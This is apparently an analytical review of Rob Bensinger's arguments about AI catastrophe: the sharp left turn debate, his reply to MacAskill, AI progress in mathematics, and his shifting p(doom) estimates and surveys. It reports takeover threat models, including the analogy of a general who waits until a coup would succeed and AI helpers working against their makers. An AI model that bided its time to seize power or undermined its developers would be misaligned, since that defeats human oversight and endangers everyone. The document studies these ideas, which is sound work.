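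Pope still thought AI could take off quickly, either by doing AI research or by gathering its own training data, but he expected this to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to test in advance. He also expected alignment to keep up. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expected none of the 88 pairs to clash disastrously. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the advances were things like more efficient arithmetic and better-tuned training, and none of them gave an AI abilities that its developers lacked.

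Pope's account of culture is also incomplete. Chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching each other but have never developed advanced technology, so something else must have let human culture keep building on itself. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* makes a different objection, that explaining one event in human history doesn't justify ruling out evolution as evidence altogether. By Pope's standard, people would have to give up most arguments from precedent. Bensinger is badly placed to make this objection, though, because he used similar reasoning in 2021. He dismissed a comparison with steam engines because brains work differently, much as Pope dismisses the comparison with brains because training works differently.

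Some argue, contrary to Soares, that alignment generalises further than abilities do. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much autonomy the AI has and how closely humans supervise it, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

### Would smooth progress make people safer?

Bensinger gave his own defence in 2025, after the philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MacAskill thought the book skipped the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, when people could use each generation of AI to help align the next.

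In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bensinger doubted that trends would hold all the way to superintelligence, because too many of them would have to hold at once. He added that a smooth rise in ability can still produce sudden effects in the world. He also pointed out that Christiano himself had put a 30% chance on a sudden takeoff in 2018. Christiano later said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he lost it. (Losing shows that progress was faster than he expected, which isn't quite the same as a break in the trend.)

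But Bensinger's main answer was that smooth progress would hardly help. He compared it to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. The book's disaster story has AI progress stalling at around the human level. He also asked readers to imagine a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. Eventually the general has enough soldiers for a coup, and tests done before then are a poor guide to what he will do next.

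Bensinger also uses this argument to defend the idea behind the sharp left turn, without needing the turn to be sharp. He expects training to leave an AI with a mess of partly conflicting drives that happen to produce good behaviour in familiar situations. As the AI gains options, even gradually, it meets situations where those drives no longer produce good behaviour. He uses evolution only to illustrate this, so his version is less vulnerable to Pope's objections.

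The example of the general is a good answer to anyone who thinks gradual growth removes the danger by itself, but it depends on him being patient and judging his chances well. A less careful general would try too early and fail, and everyone would learn from it. Smoother progress means AI systems spend longer strong enough to try something but too weak to succeed. Bensinger responds that developers would train away the warning signs they saw, and would then be relying on that fix to hold once a coup could work.

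Clara Collier, another critic of the book, withdrew her most extreme description of what it assumes in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*. But she maintained that the book's scenario makes sense only if there is a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and earlier systems.

Bensinger had also misread MacAskill, as Oliver Habryka and others told him. He had portrayed MacAskill as wanting governments to sit back while companies raced, and as expecting no great acceleration once AIs did AI research. MacAskill replied that he wanted the option of slowing down and expected massive acceleration. His best guess was three to five years of progress in one year, with a 10–20% chance of much more. Bensinger acknowledged that he had been overconfident, though he thought the review would mislead other readers too.

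Bensinger and MacAskill therefore disagreed less about speed than about what people could do with the time. In his reply, Bensinger says current alignment work is relevant but insufficient. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure it was insufficient, especially if AIs were helping. In a passage that mixes his views with a MIRI colleague's, Bensinger expected almost nothing from such help. He expected the AIs to be stumped, working against their makers, confidently wrong, or obviously getting nowhere.

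### What happened in mathematics

In April 2023 Bensinger called GPT-4 terrible at science and said he would count it as "very soon" if AI passed the human range four years later. Months before the four years were up, AI was solving mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. In his reply to MacAskill, Bensinger had suggested the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as a good guess for the next kind of milestone. AI helped prove it in November 2026.

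AI research shows a similar pattern. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments on eight open-ended research tasks while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt at each task by any of 24 human experts. AI's efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was steady, AI went from matching those attempts to its present lead in under four months.

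These results support Bensinger's view on rapid overtaking, at least where computers can do most of the work, but they give less support to the idea of a discontinuity. A steady doubling time is still a trend, however fast, and the systems involved appear to be descendants of the language models that Shah expected people to keep scaling up. The count of solved problems did break from its trend, with a six-month pace sixteen times the old yearly record. But this could easily happen with smoothly improving AI, once it became good enough to solve problems that had defeated everyone. Bensinger himself made the point that smooth improvements in ability can have sudden effects.

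His larger claim, that AI will outperform people across all the hard sciences at once, remains open. In 2023 Bensinger quoted Soares as saying that good theorem proving was very close to full AGI. The next few years should show whether that was right or whether mathematics, which doesn't depend on lab experiments, was simply easier to automate than the rest of science.

The sharp left turn is further from being tested, because Soares tied it to domains in which an AI could reshape the world, and proving theorems isn't one of them. The mathematical results do count against Bensinger's pessimistic list of what AI helpers would be like, since these systems were neither stumped nor useless on problems that human experts had failed to solve. But a person or a program can check a proof line by line, whatever the goals of the system that wrote it, and alignment researchers have no such check for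 a proposal about how a superintelligence will behave.

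## How likely does he think catastrophe is, and has his estimate changed?

Bensinger said in 2021 that he had no overall figure he felt sure of for his "p(doom)", the informal name for someone's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The closest he came was above 95%, with two conditions attached. Several better-known numbers from him are guesses about what other researchers believed, or averages of what they told him.

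### A forecast about researchers and a list for friends

In September 2017, Bensinger considered the risk that the future would permanently lose much of its value because researchers failed to solve some technical safety problem. After talking it over with a researcher outside MIRI, he predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI would put this risk above 10%. He thought this put 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, far out of line with these researchers, because that year it had estimated a 1–10% chance of a severe AI catastrophe within a century.

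Someone could make this forecast whether they personally put the risk at 15% or 90%. His own view is clearer in a list he wrote for a few friends in 2018 and later published in *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* (2021). In 2018 he thought many people around him were too gloomy. He argued that alignment was a technical problem, that people have a remarkably good record of solving those, and that one successful attempt would be enough even after ten thousand failures. He compared the task to the moon landing, which a single project could achieve however foolishly the rest of the world behaved. He also trusted MIRI's researchers, who thought the problem was solvable and, he believed, would have stopped working on it if the odds had looked too low.

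He warned that he had picked out only the hopeful considerations, so nobody can turn the list into a probability.

### Above 95%, on two conditions

In spring 2021, Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy circulated a draft report in which he split the case for AI catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities. He arrived at about a 5% chance that AI systems seeking power against human wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

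Bensinger thought this estimate was too low to be an ordinary mistake. If such a catastrophe is coming, he argued, a long and careful study of the evidence shouldn't leave anyone about 95% sure that it isn't. He suspected an instance of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which almost any claim looks unlikely if you break it into enough steps and give each step a modest probability. He also denied that a low number is the cautious choice, because 5% is just as confident a prediction as 95%. He suspected that some people lowered their estimates to avoid sounding like crackpots.

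Carlsmith replied with the example of Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. People should doubt Bob's next prediction even if it turns out to be right, so a sensible method will sometimes give a low probability to something true. Carlsmith was unsure of his own estimate, giving a range of 0.1% to 40%, and asked which of his premises Bensinger would change. The question was fair because Bensinger had admitted rejecting the conclusion without going through the premises. Another commenter objected to treating 5% and 95% symmetrically, because most events as specific as an AI takeover never happen, but also thought that multiplying the probabilities of separate steps is misleading when the steps share a common cause.

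Somebody then asked Bensinger for his own probability. He described a "science AGI" as a system that can match top human thinkers in at least two largely unrelated hard sciences. He put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 95% if

- the first such systems are about as opaque as GPT-3; and
- nothing has already upended the world order, for example by putting a single power in charge of everything.

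He thought both conditions were likely, separately and together, but didn't say how likely. If, for illustration, he had given an 80% chance to both holding, his overall probability would have been at least 76%. He also pointed out that his figure isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's because it has no end date.

### The survey

Bensinger had quoted his 2017 forecast in this argument, and Shah offered to bet against it. In May 2021 Bensinger ran a survey to find out, and published the answers in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been

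1. because humanity didn't do enough technical AI safety research;
2. because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted.

To make "enough" concrete, he asked people to imagine ten thousand top researchers working together on safety for 200 years before AGI arrived. The survey went to about 117 people at the five organisations and Open Philanthropy, along with some who had recently left OpenAI, and 44 replied. The mean answers were about 30% for the first question and 40% for the second, and the medians were 20% and 30%. One person answered about 2% to both questions, while another answered 98% and 96%. Some respondents thought the second risk was higher because AI developers might ignore a solution even if researchers found one.

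The forecast was wrong. Among researchers who named one of the five original organisations, 11 of 19 (58%) gave a probability above 10% on the first question. Among the technical researchers in that group, 10 of 15 (67%) did, still well short of 80%. Bensinger thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but he acknowledged that the result cast doubt on his original claim and that he should have hedged when he repeated it.

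The five people who gave MIRI as their employer were much more pessimistic than the rest, with a mean of 0.8 and a median of 0.7 on the second question. Those who named any other employer had a mean of 0.28. The MIRI answers are not a reliable guide to Bensinger's own view, because he removed the names and, at MIRI, had sent the survey to the research team. His view could also have affected who replied and what they said, because respondents knew who was asking and some had probably followed the argument with Carlsmith.

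Carlier, Clarke and Schuett had run a similar survey in August 2020, with 75 respondents, and got lower numbers. The mean estimate was 0.23 and the median 0.1, even though they asked about every kind of AI catastrophe, including deliberate misuse. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. Bensinger doubted that this difference explained most of the gap in estimates. He pointed out that the other survey offered fourteen answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which might have made low answers seem more normal.

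The comparison also weakens his theory that people publicly understate their estimates for fear of looking foolish. If they did, anonymous surveys should have produced higher estimates, but a reader noted that three other anonymous surveys, including this one, all produced lower averages than Bensinger's.

### "Extremely dire, but not hopeless"

When Bensinger published his 2018 list in December 2021, he added that he was now "quantitatively a bit more pessimistic", but he didn't give a probability for either year. He said he would drop the point that Yudkowsky and Soares felt good about MIRI's research, and add that AGI might turn out to be surprisingly far off. He basically agreed with Yudkowsky's bleak picture, but objected to readers who treated "very dire" as "hopeless".

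He made the same objection four months later, after Yudkowsky wrote on April Fools' Day 2022 that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity", and that doubling the chance of survival would only take it from 0% to 0%. In comments that are almost certainly his (the writer works at MIRI and links to "a survey I ran last year"), Bensinger said that the zero was obviously not literal. An estimate of a one-in-a-billion chance of success seemed crazy to him, and when asked about one in 100,000, he said it was a lot lower than his own probability. These comments rule out only the most extreme pessimism, since someone who gave humanity a 1% chance could have said the same.

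In April 2023, Bensinger wrote in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* that things looked "extremely dire, but not hopeless", and that he wouldn't be working on the problem if he were totally confident of failure. That month, in a reply that appears to be his, he wrote "We're almost certainly screwed, whatever we do", unless humanity got its act together in a massive way.

In May he added a timeframe in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. He thought people would very probably wipe themselves out within five years of inventing STEM-level AGI, and that it could take as little as three months. Under his definition of invention, the five years may begin before any such system exists.

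### What his estimate depends on

Bensinger's pessimism depends heavily on how soon AGI arrives. In 2023 he thought it was probably not 50 or 150 years away and could well be 5 or 15. If he learned that it was 200 years away, he would be "outright optimistic". If it were 50 years away, he would still call it the largest single risk people face, because even the minimum alignment work might take longer than that. He still very much expected catastrophe even if a public panic delayed superintelligence by twenty years, from 2035 to 2055.

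He also thought that neither AI researchers nor the wider world was taking the problem seriously. Moskovitz and the writer Stefan Schubert both thought he had underrated this part of the argument. Nine of his ten reasons were about AI and only one was about how people would respond, which Schubert considered fine for a warning but not for a prediction. If the outcome depends on what society will do, which nobody knows, then nobody should be very confident of catastrophe.

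Bensinger answered in a second essay that April. He agreed that uncertainty about society was one of his largest reasons for hope, though the chance of a brilliant technical idea might be a larger one. But he said his argument needed only weak claims about society, such as that if fifty large companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one would. Even if each company had only a 5% chance of using it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 92%. He didn't think he needed a detailed theory of politics to doubt that governments would prevent this, which would be much harder than anything they had done before.

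This is a reasonable answer to Schubert, as long as the task is that hard. If alignment needed only ordinary care and a few sensible rules, the behavior of governments and companies would matter a great deal, and Bensinger would need a much better theory of it. His confidence about society therefore comes mostly from his confidence about the technical problem.

Bensinger also argues that there are many ways to fail and few ways to succeed. For example, if survival required ten independent things to go right, each with a 90% chance, the chance of survival would be only about 35%.

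This is the same arithmetic that Bensinger distrusted when Carlsmith used it to reach a low probability of doom. More recently, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* criticised a blogger for dividing the argument for doom into five stages, because even at 90% each they multiply to 59%. Both calculations can mislead because the steps are rarely independent. A society competent enough to manage the first step is more likely to manage the other nine, and if one underlying cause settled all ten, the chance of survival would be 90% rather than 35%.

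Bensinger partly concedes this. He says NASA usually launches its rockets successfully even though many things have to go right at once, so he doesn't regard the argument as decisive. He uses it only to show how a person could rationally reach a high p(doom) when enough other evidence points that way. This is a much more modest use of the argument, and it means a high estimate depends almost entirely on the evidence about alignment.

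### Doubting the whole model

Aryeh Englander raised a broader objection with Yudkowsky, and Bensinger quotes their exchange in a footnote to his 2023 list. Englander thought he understood the main arguments for danger but not why some people were so sure of them. He argued that Christiano, Shah and the economist Robin Hanson thought about AI in other ways that implied much less risk, and that one of them might be right. If someone is 70% sure of a model that gives a 99% chance of doom, and the rival models give an average of 10%, their overall estimate should be about 72%.

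Yudkowsky replied that "you can't milk success out of uncertainty". He argued that someone who doesn't understand rockets shouldn't expect one to land on target, and that recruiting more optimists with different theories won't help it fly. Even a doomed world will always contain people who say it isn't doomed, he said, so anyone who defers to them could never notice that things had become really bad.

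He is right that the existence of optimists is weak evidence, but so is the existence of pessimists, since big new technologies usually have both. People should change their estimates based on the quality of the rival arguments, and Englander had asked for models to be weighted, not for every optimist to count equally. The rocket comparison also assumes that a good outcome is a small target that people don't know how to hit, which is false under some of the rival models.

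Bensinger's 2018 list is closer to Englander's view than the footnote is. In it, he wrote that knowing so little about alignment was a reason to avoid confident pessimism, though not a reason for optimism. In 2023 he still agreed that the future is hard to predict, but he thought the central worry was simple enough to fit in a tweet, so a person could be confident about it without predicting the details. An argument that short is easier to check than a long one, but it can still have a false premise.

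### From the 2010s to the 2020s

In December 2023 Bensinger tried to get people on Twitter to argue about specific claims instead of sorting each other into tribes. *AI Views Snapshots* (2023) offered them a chart for their probabilities on a series of statements about AI. One statement was that AI would disempower humanity within ten years of surpassing the best human scientists at science and engineering research. Surpassing them is a higher bar than STEM-level AGI. Bensinger linked to an image of his own answers but didn't write them out, so the post's text gives no p(doom) for him. One commenter, citing his chart, said he thought it about 90% likely that technical research was less useful than policy work for preventing AI catastrophes.

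If the commenter read the chart correctly, Bensinger's strategy had changed a great deal. In 2018 he said alignment didn't require massive coordination, and he was glad governments weren't leading AI research because he thought they would complicate things. In 2024 he posted an update on the new strategy and teams that MIRI had announced that year, and by March 2026 he was urging people to see the documentary *The AI Doc*, which he called excellent.

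He had also come to expect AGI sooner. In 2015 he had written on MIRI's behalf that AGI would come "possibly in the next few decades". In June 2024 he responded to a report by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AGI within a few years. Bensinger agreed that AGI and superintelligence were coming soon, though he thought Aschenbrenner's arguments for this had many gaps.

He had also become more outspoken. By 2023 he had decided that the main obstacle was that people were too nervous to say what they privately thought about AGI, and he wanted everyone to be "way too blunt and candid". He made an exception for the details of how AGI might arrive, because debating them in public could help someone build it sooner.

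It is much harder to tell how far his probability of catastrophe has moved. His December 2021 remark is direct evidence that it rose after 2018, but only "a bit". The change from 2015 to 2023 looks larger, but in 2015 he called the risk high "if we do nothing to avert it", and by 2023 he thought the world had done far too little. He could have held the same view of the danger all along and become gloomier only because people hadn't acted on it.
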